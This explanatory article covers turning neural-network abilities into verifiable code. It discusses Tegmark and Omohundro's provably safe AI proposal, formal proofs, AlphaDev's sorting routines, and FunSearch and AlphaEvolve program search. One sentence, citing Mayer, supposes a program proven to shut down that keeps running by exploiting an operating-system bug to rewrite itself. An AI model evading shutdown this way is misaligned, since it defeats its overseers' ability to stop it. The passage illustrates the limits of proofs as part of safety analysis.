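# Algorithm discovery with language models and the cost of turning AI capabilities into code

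## The claim that neural networks' skills can be rewritten as code

Most of the abilities people now associate with artificial intelligence, such as translating text or recognising objects in photographs, come from trained neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple operations, mainly multiplications and additions. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Nobody picks the weights one by one, and a large language model (a network trained to predict and produce text) can have around a trillion of them.

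A program also turns inputs into outputs, but it consists of explicit instructions, with loops, comparisons and named variables. Some AI safety researchers want to move abilities from networks into programs, because mathematicians and machines can prove what a program will do. They also claim that this need not reduce performance. Their proposal depends on program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program that meets a given goal, set of examples or specification. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) traces the field to the logician Alonzo Church in 1957.

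### Why programs are easier to prove things about

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) includes binary addition among its tasks for language models. The task begins with a specification, a precise, machine-readable statement of what the program must do. Given two lists of zeros and ones, the program must return another list of zeros and ones that represents the sum of the two input numbers. The code works through the digits from the smallest place value upwards and carries a one when necessary, but the specification doesn't mention carrying.

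The proof then ties the code to the specification for every possible input. For addition it rests on one fact about the loop. After *k* digits, let *A* and *B* be the values of the input digits read so far, *R* the value of the output digits written so far, and *c* the carry. Then

R + c·2^k = A + B

holds before the first digit, and each pass through the loop preserves it, so it holds at the end for lists of any length. Formal verification means a proof of this sort that a machine has checked. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of verified code for classical algorithms, uses the same division into specification, implementation and proof. Testing cannot do the same job, since there are too many inputs to try. Bursuc and colleagues point to Shellshock, a security hole that sat in the Unix operating system's Bash shell for 25 years before anyone found it.

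A network that has learned to add may pass every test, but it consists of weights, with no loop or variable named "carry" that a proof could refer to. A proof about all inputs has to account for the combined effect of those weights.

People do prove things about networks directly. A yearly contest compares the tools for doing so, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest round, which compared them on speed and on how well they scale. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove something closer to correctness. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) to pick the largest of *K* numbers, which a programmer can do in a few lines of code, and proved lower bounds on its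 accuracy with 102 different proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network worked. Even for this simple task, the main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors, which are small discrepancies between the simplified explanation and the actual weights that accumulate and have no pattern that would allow a short proof.

Programs do have this advantage, but proving things about them is still hard. Only a tiny fraction of the world's software is formally verified, because verification takes far more human labour than programming.

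### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument

The best-known statement of the proposal comes from the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want powerful AI to run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. George Necula proposed the idea in 1998 for modest guarantees, such as that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend it to AI systems as a whole, and would have hardware that refuses to run anything without a valid proof. They expect that such code will generally not be a neural network, because the insides of language models look too messy to verify. (They call this expectation controversial themselves.)

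They break the work into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task requires. Machine learning already does this better than people for many tasks; nobody can write by hand a translator as good as the learned ones.
2. Write the specification. They want people to keep this step, with help from AI.
3. Generate code that meets the specification.
4. Generate a proof that the code meets it.

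They consider the last two steps the hard ones. People have done both for an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, but it took enormous effort, and the proposal depends on AI doing both quickly and at scale.

They are optimistic about proofs because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length, so finding one can be very hard. Checking one is simple enough that a checker for the Metamath proof language takes about 300 lines of Python. Finding a proof also becomes much easier if the problem can be split. When a machine can search separately for the two halves of a proof of length 2*n*, it has to cover about 2^n + 2^n strings instead of 2^(2n). With *n* = 20, that is about two million strings instead of a trillion. A person then needs to trust only the specification and the checker, and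 never has to read the proof.

A later, extreme case comes from mathematics. CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic produced with its model Claude in late 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in the proof language Lean. Lean's users confirmed within a day that it proves the original statement, but no human yet knows why the theorem is true.

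The third step is an argument about performance. Neural networks are very good at learning because they are differentiable, so calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. A search through Python programs has no such guide and has to try discrete alternatives in an exponentially large space. But this advantage exists only during training. A trained network is just one of many massively parallel computations that the same chips could run. Verified software that replicates what the network does should therefore perform as well, and might run more efficiently.

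The claim is trivially true in one sense, because anyone can write out a network's multiplications and additions as a program, weights included, and get identical outputs. But that program would be exactly as hard to verify as the network. The argument requires a program that performs as well as the network and also has the kind of structure that made the addition proof short. The distinction between learning and execution doesn't show that such a program exists for every ability, since training might find functions whose shortest good description is more or less the weights themselves.

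Tegmark and Omohundro cite evidence that traditional methods can beat networks at what they describe as low-dimensional interpolation. It comes from *Precision Machine Learning* (2022), in which Michaud, Liu and Tegmark fitted formulas from Feynman's physics lectures with both networks and a classical method that joins neighbouring data points with flat pieces. Given equal numbers of parameters, the classical method was more accurate on problems with one or two input variables, but networks could be more accurate on problems with more. The classical method's error shrinks as N^(−2/d), where *N* is the number of parameters and *d* the number of input variables. The networks' error often shrank as though *d* were 2, at least at first. With six input variables, halving the error requires eight times as many parameters for the classical method, but only twice as many for a network that follows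 this early trend.

Michaud, Liu and Tegmark's explanation is that networks seem to discover that a formula such as x₁·x₂·x₃ breaks into steps that each involve two variables, which gives them an advantage over that particular classical method. But the formula itself is a tiny program, as exact as computer arithmetic allows, so code is more accurate than the network once somebody knows the structure. The experiment doesn't show what happens when no formula is known, as with recognising a face, and abilities in vision and language are the more important test of the claim that skills can be rewritten as code without loss.

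### How much can a system put into code?

Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways to get the code. In the first, a language model writes it. They compare this to a physicist writing down the laws of motion for others to program, even though the physicist's brain is as opaque as any neural network. In the second, another AI examines the first one's network and works out what that network has learned. The second approach is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs by examining its weights and internal activity.

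They themselves raise a worry about the first route. Humans are the only species that can turn what they know into explicit rules at all well, so a system may need to reach at least artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability in all areas, before it can convert *all* of its own knowledge into code. Some researchers think that would be too late, since the method would arrive after the danger it is supposed to prevent. Delegating the job to a second AI looks like a way around this, because the second AI can read every weight and record every neuron in the first, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

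Tegmark (2023) presented the approach to safety researchers in *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk that December. The demonstration was again binary addition. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add, used an automatic procedure to turn it into Python, and proved in the verification language Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. He also predicted that the great majority of a large language model's parameters store facts, not algorithms. If so, the facts might be moved into a database, leaving only a small part that needs proofs.

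Two years later, in another talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectured, about the first route, that the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. Cats can't code, while people can put a modest fraction of what their brains know into Python. If so, systems approaching superintelligence will be very good at analysing what they know and exporting it as provably safe code. His more recent abstract, *Neural network interpretability* (Tegmark, 2026), takes the same position and describes the goal as AI systems that "self-export" their algorithms and knowledge into verified code.

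Tegmark's claim that the extractable share grows with capability is a conjecture, and his support for it is a comparison of two species. Even if true, it would help less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, the amount of knowledge that can't be extracted can grow even as the extractable share rises. If that share rises from 10% to 50% while total knowledge increases tenfold, the remainder grows more than fivefold. Second, the conjecture doesn't resolve the 2023 worry about timing, because it implies that extraction works best for the systems that are most dangerous to run without it. Either extraction would have to become good enough before systems become that dangerous, or people would have to confine the most capable networks to writing code, as Tegmark recommends.

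### Three meanings of distillation into code

Distillation into code means producing an ordinary program that does a task that otherwise needs a trained neural network. Discussions of it tend to conflate three activities that start from different materials.

Algorithm discovery starts from a task and a scoring function, an automatic test that runs a candidate program and returns a number for how good it is. A search then looks for programs with high scores. It can find only what is in its search space, the set of programs or solutions that the problem's set-up allows it to reach. In evolutionary program search, a language model rewrites earlier programs, the scoring function ranks the results, and the model rewrites the good ones again. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps without a person directing each one. In many of these cases, no network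 ever did the task itself, and a network instead helped write a program that replaced an older program.

Behaviour matching starts with a network that already has the skill. A person or an automated system writes a program that does the same task and judges it only by its outputs, so its method may be completely different from the network's. The result is typically a programmatic policy, a program that chooses the actions in a game or control task in place of a trained network.

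Extraction starts from a network's weights and aims to recover the method the network uses. Michaud and colleagues built an automatic system, MIPS, that did this successfully for addition. Their network passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each digit to the next. When they plotted these states, the points fell into four tight clusters, which is what two bits would produce, one for the output digit and one for the carry. The network had represented the carry in an imprecise, continuous form, which MIPS could convert into a discrete variable.

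Safety requires a program that does a network's job about as well as the network does and that people can prove things about. The program therefore has to match the network's behaviour only in the loose sense of equal success at the task. Exact imitation isn't needed, since the proof concerns the specification, and it may not even be desirable, since a perfect copy would reproduce the network's mistakes. Extraction is one way to get such a program. Algorithm discovery produces one only when the task has a usable score and the resulting program performs as well as the best network. Finding a faster routine for something that was always code doesn't move any ability out of a network. It does show that AI can write excellent programs when a score guides it, which is encouraging for the third step but is a narrower result.

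### Competitive code and what it costs

Competitive code is a program that performs at least as well as the best alternative for the same task. The alternative may be hand-written code or a trained network, and a program can beat all existing hand-written code but still perform far worse than a network.

Searching for such a program takes computing time and calls to a language model. Scoring the candidates requires building a test that separates good programs from bad ones and running it on each candidate.

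Writing a specification takes thought, and for some requirements nobody knows how to do it. Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, argues that one can prove an addition program correct without already having addition. One needs only the properties that a correct adder must satisfy, which are usually shorter to state than the program. The specification of Bursuc and colleagues instead uses the existing plus sign for whole numbers. Writing a specification is manageable for a chess program, but Mayer objects that a requirement such as not killing humans needs a formal way to refer to a human, which nobody has. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with easier cases, such as a guarantee that no one can get into a computer without valid credentials.

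Proving that the code behaves as intended takes further work. In *Cyber Defence*, a *New York Times* article, Metz reports that experts need years to verify an application by hand, and that several companies are building AI to do it in hours or days. Even a finished proof covers only what the formal model includes. Mayer gives the example of a program that has been proven to always shut down within a day, but keeps running after it exploits a bug in the operating system to rewrite itself.

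The last cost is any loss of performance against the network, which Tegmark and Omohundro expect to be zero. Any such loss recurs with each run, whereas search, specification, proof and scoring are mostly fixed costs of obtaining the program. The marginal cost of a run therefore includes both computing and worse results. If the fixed cost is *F* and each run costs *m* with the program and *M* with the network, the program recovers its fixed cost after F / (M − m) runs, provided that *m* is smaller than *M*. If it isn't, the program never recovers that cost, and the case for it depends on the value of the proof.

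## Sorting routines found by reinforcement learning: AlphaDev

AlphaDev is a Google DeepMind system that searches for short, fast programs. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used it mainly to find routines that sort three, four or five numbers. The baseline was hand-written sorting code that people had been improving for decades, rather than a trained network.

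These small routines matter because a program that sorts a million numbers usually splits the list into smaller and smaller pieces, then sorts the smallest pieces with a routine like these. One long sort may call the routine many thousands of times.

AlphaDev used no pretrained language model. Its network learned only from the programs it built during training, so it is a useful comparison for later systems whose models were trained on large amounts of human code.

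### Writing a program as a game

AlphaDev writes assembly, the elementary instructions that a processor carries out. Small sorts need only a few types of instruction. A move copies a value between memory and registers, the few storage slots inside the processor. A compare records which of two values is larger. A conditional move copies a value only if the last comparison had a particular result.

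Mankowitz and colleagues turned writing such a program into a single-player game. The game's state is the program so far and the contents of memory and registers after running it on a set of test inputs. Each turn adds one legal instruction. The reward combines correctness, based on comparing the outputs with the correctly sorted lists, and speed. For speed, the researchers either penalised long programs or measured running time on real processors. The game is hard partly because one wrong instruction can ruin an otherwise correct program.

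The player is an extension of AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go. (DeepMind's AlphaTensor had earlier applied a similar approach to matrix multiplication.) It chooses and learns as follows:

1. A neural network reads the state. It outputs a probability for each possible next instruction and a value, which is an estimate of the reward still to come.
2. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search tries out many continuations. It follows the network's probabilities closely at first, then shifts towards continuations with high estimated values.
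3. The system picks its next instruction at random, favouring those that the search visited most often.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the visit counts and its values match the rewards that followed. The next search then wastes less time on bad continuations.

AlphaDev's network estimates correctness and running time separately. Timing programs on real machines is slow, so the system relied on the running-time estimate for almost all of them and timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. The researchers also removed many pointless moves by hand, for example by forbidding two comparisons in a row. Training used up to 16 cores of Google's AI chips, plus up to 512 processes playing the game, and took at most two days.

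### One instruction fewer for three numbers

The best human code for this job implements a sorting network, a fixed series of compare-and-swap steps that each put two values in order. For three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, the steps are:

1. Put *b* and *c* in order. Call the smaller one *B* and the larger one *C*.
2. Put *a* and *C* in order. The larger is the largest of all three numbers. Call the smaller one *mid*.
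3. Put *B* and *mid* in order, which settles the smallest and middle numbers.

Each step takes four instructions: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. The copy saves a value that would otherwise be lost when it is overwritten. Three steps take 12 instructions, and loading the numbers from memory and storing them again takes six more, for a total of 18.

AlphaDev's version has 17, because it leaves out the copy in step 3. After step 2, one register still holds the original *a*. If *low* is the register that will end up with the smallest number, the two versions of step 3 are:

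```
Sorting network                 AlphaDev
copy mid into low               (low already holds a)
compare B with low              compare B with low
if B was smaller, low = B       if B was smaller, low = B
if not, mid = B                 if not, mid = B
```

AlphaDev's version is correct even though it compares *B* with *a* instead of *mid*. *mid* is the smaller of *a* and *C*, so it differs from *a* only when *a* is larger than *C*. In that case *B* ≤ *C* < *a*, because step 1 already put *B* and *C* in order, so *B* is the smallest number and *C*, which is already in *mid*, is the middle one. Mankowitz and colleagues call this change the swap move, and express it as computing min(*A*, *B*) where the network computes min(*A*, *B*, *C*).

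Trusting the program doesn't require finding that argument, though. A program that only moves and compares numbers treats 1, 2, 3 exactly as it treats 10, 20, 30, so only the order of the inputs matters. Three numbers have 13 possible orderings, counting ties, so testing all 13 is enough to prove that the program sorts correctly, even though testing usually can't replace proof.

### How much faster the programs were

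Mankowitz and colleagues tested fixed sorts, which always take the same number of inputs, and variable sorts, which take any number up to a limit. The table also includes VarInt, a routine that decodes whole numbers in Google's Protocol Buffers data format. The latencies are processor-clock counts, and lower is better.

| Routine | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, human | Latency, AlphaDev | Latency, human |
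|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 17 | 18 | | |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | | |
| Sort 5 | 42 | 46 | | |
| Variable sort, up to 3 | 21 | 33 | 236,498 | 246,040 |
| Variable sort, up to 4 | 37 | 66 | 279,339 | 294,963 |
| Variable sort, up to 5 | 63 | 115 | 312,079 | 331,198 |
| VarInt | 27 | 31 | 97,184 | 295,358 |

The variable sorts show the largest savings in length. The human versions check how many numbers there are and call a separate network for each case. AlphaDev's version for up to four numbers sorts the first three, then puts the fourth in place with a shortened routine. But when the researchers had AlphaDev optimise for speed instead of length, its variable sorts were only 4% to 6% faster than the human ones. Length is a poor guide to speed in programs with branches, where the program chooses which instructions to run next. Mankowitz and colleagues found that among variable sorts of up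 to five numbers, longer programs tended to be faster. On a programming-contest problem, AlphaDev found a 29-instruction program that ran about 12% faster than a 13-instruction human solution by replacing slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

The VarInt routine was about three times as fast as the human-written one for single values. The evidence that it is correct is weaker than for the sorting routines, because the researchers checked it on 80 inputs covering common uses, not on every case.

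DeepMind's researchers translated the fixed sorts into C++ and contributed them to libc++, the standard C++ library of the LLVM compiler project. Klauser (2022), in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, dates the change to 8 April 2022, more than a year before the *Nature* paper. These routines had not been changed in over a decade. On an Intel Skylake processor with 32-bit integers, sorting time fell by 71% for five numbers, 9% for 16 numbers and 1% for 262,144 numbers. On long arrays of these integers, the gain was 1.7% on an ARM processor and too small to separate from noise on an AMD one. Long arrays of floating-point numbers became about 1% slower on the Intel processor.

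Most of the gain on short lists probably came from removing branches rather than from the saved instruction. The library's old routines contained branches. A processor guesses which way a branch will go and loses time when it guesses wrong, which happens often with random data. AlphaDev's routines use conditional moves instead. The four-number sort is the clearest evidence. AlphaDev's version has 28 instructions, the same as the human sorting network, yet the library's four-number sort took 64% less time on the same Intel processor. The programmer zeux (2023) also published test code for the missing copy and reported that leaving it out made no difference to speed. Branch-free sorting wasn't new either. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) had already proposed sorting networks as the small routines inside library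 sorts.

How much a user gains also depends on the larger program that contains the routines. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) put them inside quicksort, a standard method for sorting long lists. The best of three configurations was about 1.25 times as fast on random arrays of 10,000 numbers, and the gain shrank on longer arrays.

DeepMind also used AlphaDev on hashing, which turns data into a short code so that a program can look it up quickly. In *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) report that the resulting function is 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes and has been released in Abseil, an open-source library. A hash function has no single right output, and its quality depends on how rarely it gives different inputs the same code. A search could therefore in principle trade some quality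 for speed, which it can't do in sorting.

### Shorter and faster programs by hand

Mankowitz and colleagues said they had proved by brute force that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. Within weeks, Neri (2023) published two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15 and no branches, but uses arithmetic instructions and a small lookup table to work out where each number belongs. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, later confirmed the original claim for programs made only of moves, comparisons and conditional moves, so it holds within that search space but not for assembly in general.

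Neri also wrote a plain C++ version, which he doesn't claim as original. Compilers turned it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's program, but in his tests AlphaDev's program took 6% to 29% longer. In Ullrich and Hack's measurements, however, AlphaDev's routine was slightly faster than the best of Neri's when timed alone and slightly slower when used inside quicksort.

Some people also claimed that a chatbot could find the same saving as AlphaDev when prompted. If the prompt contained the 18-instruction program, the chatbot would only have to spot one unnecessary line in a correct program, which is much easier than starting from an empty program, as AlphaDev did.

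### Systematic enumeration against learned search

Ullrich and Hack looked for the same routines, which they call sorting kernels, without any machine learning. Their programs start with the numbers already in registers, so AlphaDev's 17 instructions for three numbers correspond to 11 of theirs. They allow four types of instruction, each of which names two registers. With *n* numbers, *m* spare registers and a length of ℓ instructions, the search space contains

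(4(n + m)²)^ℓ

programs. With one spare register, that is about 10^20 programs for three numbers, 10^40 for four and 10^71 for five.

Their search extends partial programs one instruction at a time and records what each one leaves in the registers for every ordering of the inputs. If two partial programs leave the same contents, it keeps only one. It drops any program that has overwritten every copy of one of the numbers, since that number can't be recovered. It also drops a program when too few instructions remain to sort even one of the orderings. Finally, it measures progress by counting the distinct arrangements that remain. Three different numbers start in six possible arrangements and a finished sort leaves one, so the search discards partial programs that have too many left compared with the best. This last rule saves the most time, but its strictest settings can discard some of the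 shortest programs.

| Numbers to sort | Programs examined, enumeration | Programs examined, AlphaDev | Time, enumeration | Time, AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,000 | 400,000 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 70,000 | 1 million | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 6 million | 6 million | 11 minutes | about 17.5 hours |

Ullrich and Hack ran enumeration on what they describe as a standard notebook, while AlphaDev ran on Google's specialised chips. They took AlphaDev's times from published results because its full code wasn't public, so this is not a controlled comparison. But differences in set-up are unlikely to explain a gap in times of a factor of about 100 or more.

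Ullrich and Hack's enumeration also found all 5,602 kernels of the minimum length for sorting three numbers, and they timed every one. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds on their test and the slowest took 10.9, so length alone can't identify the fastest kernel. AlphaDev's kernel took 6.7 milliseconds, and a simple hand-written C++ version took 6.6. Mankowitz and colleagues had found an almost perfect correlation between length and running time for branch-free sorts, but they compared programs of different lengths. Inside quicksort the differences were smaller, with 759 milliseconds for the best enumerated kernel and 787 for AlphaDev's.

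AlphaDev did not improve on the ordinary sorting network for four numbers, which has 20 instructions. A two-week exhaustive search showed that no kernel of 19 instructions exists, so the network could not be shortened.

Changing the allowed instructions made more difference than searching harder among the original ones. Processors also have instructions that return the smaller or larger of two values. An ordinary three-number sorting network written with these ran in 5.29 milliseconds, already faster than the best of the 5,602 kernels. Enumeration then took less than 4 milliseconds to find a shorter version, which ran in 4.57 milliseconds.

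Ullrich and Hack's method succeeded because they built knowledge of sorting into it, so the result doesn't show that classical search is better in general. They also tried several general-purpose classical methods, including logic solvers and automated planners. Some found programs that sort three numbers, but none found one for four, even with a week of computing on a larger machine. Their own method measures progress by counting the remaining arrangements, which works very well for sorting but would be useless for a hash function. AlphaDev also had hand-made rules, but the same system could be applied to decoding and hashing, where it learned its own estimate of progress.

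The variable sorts are the best evidence for learned search. Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with stochastic search, which makes random changes to a program and tends to keep the improvements. Given a nearly optimal program to start from and at least as much computing, stochastic search matched AlphaDev on the fixed sorts in less time. On the variable sorts it produced slower programs than AlphaDev, even though it examined up to 31 trillion candidates and AlphaDev at most 12 million. Ullrich and Hack have not tested their stronger classical method on the variable sorts, because they searched only for branch-free programs.

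For very short branch-free programs, then, learned search had no advantage over enumeration by people who understood the problem, though it might gain one as programs get longer. AlphaDev examined 57 times as many programs as enumeration for three numbers, 14 times as many for four and about the same number for five. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and checking each candidate becomes an obstacle for both methods because the number of orderings to test, including ties, rises from 541 for five numbers to 4,683 for six and 47,293 for seven. An ordinary sorting network needs testing only on lists of zeros and ones, but this shortcut fails for assembly programs in general. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts every such list of length four but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They had to restrict the search to programs for which the shortcut is valid to reach six,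 seven and eight numbers, and they gave the system correct but imperfect solutions to learn from. The system saved three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight.

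## How a language model searches for programs

Unlike AlphaDev's network, a language model has been trained on a lot of human code, so it can write a plausible program at the first attempt. It is much less reliable at writing a program better than any that exists, or at recognising when it has. Evolutionary program search makes up for both weaknesses through scoring and repeated rewriting.

The standard example is Google DeepMind's FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space". Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it to work on several open problems in mathematics and to find rules for packing items into bins (*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, 2023). The cap set problem shows most clearly how it works.

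### The cap set problem

A point in dimension *n* is a list of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3^n points. Three different points form a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one.

In dimension 1, the points 0, 1 and 2 form a line, so a cap set can have at most two points. In dimension 2, which has nine points, the largest cap sets have four, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. These four contain no line because three different points on a line must use all three digits in at least one position, and none of the four has a 2. By the same argument, the 2^n points without a 2 form a cap set in every dimension n, but larger ones exist from dimension 3 onwards. The maximum is 9, 20, 45 and 112 in dimensions 3 to 6, where leaving out the 2s gives 8, 16, 32 and 64. Nobody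 knows the maximum in higher dimensions. In dimension 8, which has 6,561 points, the largest known cap set before FunSearch had 496.

Searching through the sets themselves is hopeless, since dimension 8 offers around 3^1600 candidates. FunSearch instead looks for a short program that builds a good set. The researchers wrote most of that program themselves and kept it fixed. They call this part the skeleton:

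```
give every point a number, using priority(point)
start with an empty set
go through the points from the highest number to the lowest:
    add the point, unless it would complete a line
the score is the size of the finished set
```

The skeleton can only produce cap sets, so the search can't go wrong there. The language model rewrites nothing except the function `priority`.

The starting version of `priority` returns 0 for every point, so the skeleton goes through the points in dictionary order and keeps exactly those with no 2. It rejects any point that contains a 2 because that point forms a line with two earlier points already in the set, one made by changing all its 2s to 0s and the other by changing them all to 1s. The search in dimension 8 therefore starts from a score of 2^8 = 256, a little over half the record.

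### The loop

FunSearch keeps its programs in a database with ten separate populations, which it calls islands. With the settings used for cap sets, the whole procedure is:

```
put a copy of the starting program on each of the 10 islands

repeat, on many machines at once:
    pick an island at random
    pick two of its programs, favouring high scores and short code
    build a prompt from the two, with the lower-scoring one first
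    ask the language model for 4 new versions
    for each new version:
        run it, within limits on time and memory
        if it finishes with a valid result, store it on the island with its score

every 4 hours:
    empty the 5 islands whose best programs score lowest
    restart each with the best program from a surviving island
```

The prompt looks like unfinished code. It contains the two earlier functions, named `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, followed by only the first line of `priority_v2`. The model writes the rest, and since the versions appear in ascending order of score, a better function is the natural continuation. Two examples worked better than one, and adding more than two improved results little.

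The language model was Codey, a fast code model that DeepMind did not train further for these tasks. Romera-Paredes and colleagues preferred speed to quality because their results took on the order of a million samples. Fifteen copies of the model wrote programs while about 150 ordinary processors ran them. Each cap set program had 30 seconds to run and two gigabytes of memory.

The search uses separate islands because a single population tends to fill up with variants of one mediocre program that no small change can improve. Different islands get stuck on different programs, and the resets replace the programs on the worst islands with copies of programs from the better ones.

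Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every test input into clusters. It picks cluster *i*, with score *s_i*, with probability

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

and then favours shorter programs inside that cluster. The "temperature" *T* starts at 0.1, falls towards zero as the island fills up with 30,000 programs, and then returns to 0.1. Even at 0.1, a cluster that scores one point higher than another is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to be picked. Selection on an island is therefore close to always taking the best cluster, which leaves variety mainly to the separate islands and to the randomness of the model.

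### A cap set of 512 points

FunSearch matched the best known sizes in dimensions 3 to 7 and found a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8. In words, the evolved function from Romera-Paredes and colleagues does the following, with the digits numbered from 0 to 7:

```
start with 8
if the point has no 0:
    add 64
    multiply by 1.5 for each matching pair among digits 1 and 7, 2 and 6, 3 and 5
otherwise:
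    halve for each matching pair among digits 1 and 7, 2 and 6
for each digit, from left to right:
    not a 0:                   add 1
    the first 0:               multiply by 4
    the last of several 0s:    halve
    any other 0:               multiply by 8 / 2^(number of 0s before it)
multiply by 1.5 for each matching pair among digits 1 and 7, 2 and 6
```

Most of this arithmetic has no obvious purpose, but the researchers learned much more from it than they could have from a bare list of 512 points. They noticed that the function keeps comparing the same pairs of digits, and that the first 128 points it adds contain no 0. These turned out to be exactly the points without a 0 in which at least two of the three pairs match. From this they worked out explicit rules for all 512 points, in four groups of 128.

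However, nobody has to understand the function to trust the result. Any two points determine the third point that would complete a line, so a computer can check the result by looking up just one point for each of the 130,816 pairs. Because this check is so easy, an unreliable model does no harm.

Only four of the 140 runs reached 512. Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported this figure themselves, and *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites it as part of a "reproducibility crisis". That term seems too strong for a result that anyone can verify in moments. The figure matters more because it shows how much effort a success takes, which is 35 runs on average. Someone who tried ten runs would have about a one in four chance of seeing one. Other tasks were easier, and on a related problem described below, all 15 runs beat the previous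 record.

### Which parts of FunSearch mattered

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports tests of the system with parts removed. The tests used the related problem of building admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions. Each variant had five runs, and the target was a complete set of 3,003 vectors.

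| Variant | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (the starting prompt every time) | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to tell whether a setup that succeeded twice is better than one that succeeded once. The average set sizes are more informative, and they fell most in the runs without the skeleton and the runs without evolution. Runs with a single island still found large sets.

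The researchers also replaced the language model with random edits, such as inserting a new operation or changing a constant. They tuned these edits using FunSearch's best programs, so that the edits could in principle reproduce those programs. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run was at least 240 vectors short. When the full system succeeded, it completed the set within about 2.5 million programs. So much of the system's success depends on the model's knowledge of how people write code.

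### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve is DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, and it set new records on about a fifth of the more than 50 mathematical problems that its developers tried. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, keep the same basic loop but relax most of its restrictions:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code under revision | One Python function of 10 to 20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
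| Programs sampled | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Better results with stronger ones |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips in parallel |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, their results and background material |
| Goals | One score | Several scores at once |

The user marks the parts of a file that the system may change. The model usually returns edits, each with a passage to find and its replacement, because rewriting hundreds of lines for every small change would be wasteful. The system uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, to generate most of the ideas, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

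The prompt can include equations, research papers, and the scores and outputs of earlier programs. The model can also write instructions for its own prompts, and these instructions evolve in a separate database. The system scores programs in stages, starting with tests that need little compute, so that poor programs fail before they reach the tests that need more. A separate call to a language model can grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity.

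A FunSearch program for cap sets builds the set directly, whereas AlphaEvolve can also evolve a search procedure that runs for a fixed time and returns the best solution it finds. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction suits highly symmetric solutions and that evolved search procedures suit irregular ones.

The drop from millions of programs to thousands is large, but the two systems differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what caused it. Outsiders can't test AlphaEvolve itself because its code is not public, but they can test two open-source systems that work in broadly the same way. Robert Lange and two colleagues published ShinkaEvolve in 2025, and Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve the same year.

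### Two simple methods against ShinkaEvolve

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether code evolution needs to be this complex. It compared ShinkaEvolve, which has tens of adjustable settings, with two methods that each fit in a single Python file.

Independent sampling repeatedly gives the language model the same prompt, and the model writes each program without seeing the earlier ones. The method then runs all the programs and keeps the best one.

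Sequential sampling generates 20 programs with the language model and picks three at random, regardless of score, from those that ran successfully. It adds these three and their scores to the prompt and generates 20 more. It has no islands, and it starts again from scratch after ten rounds.

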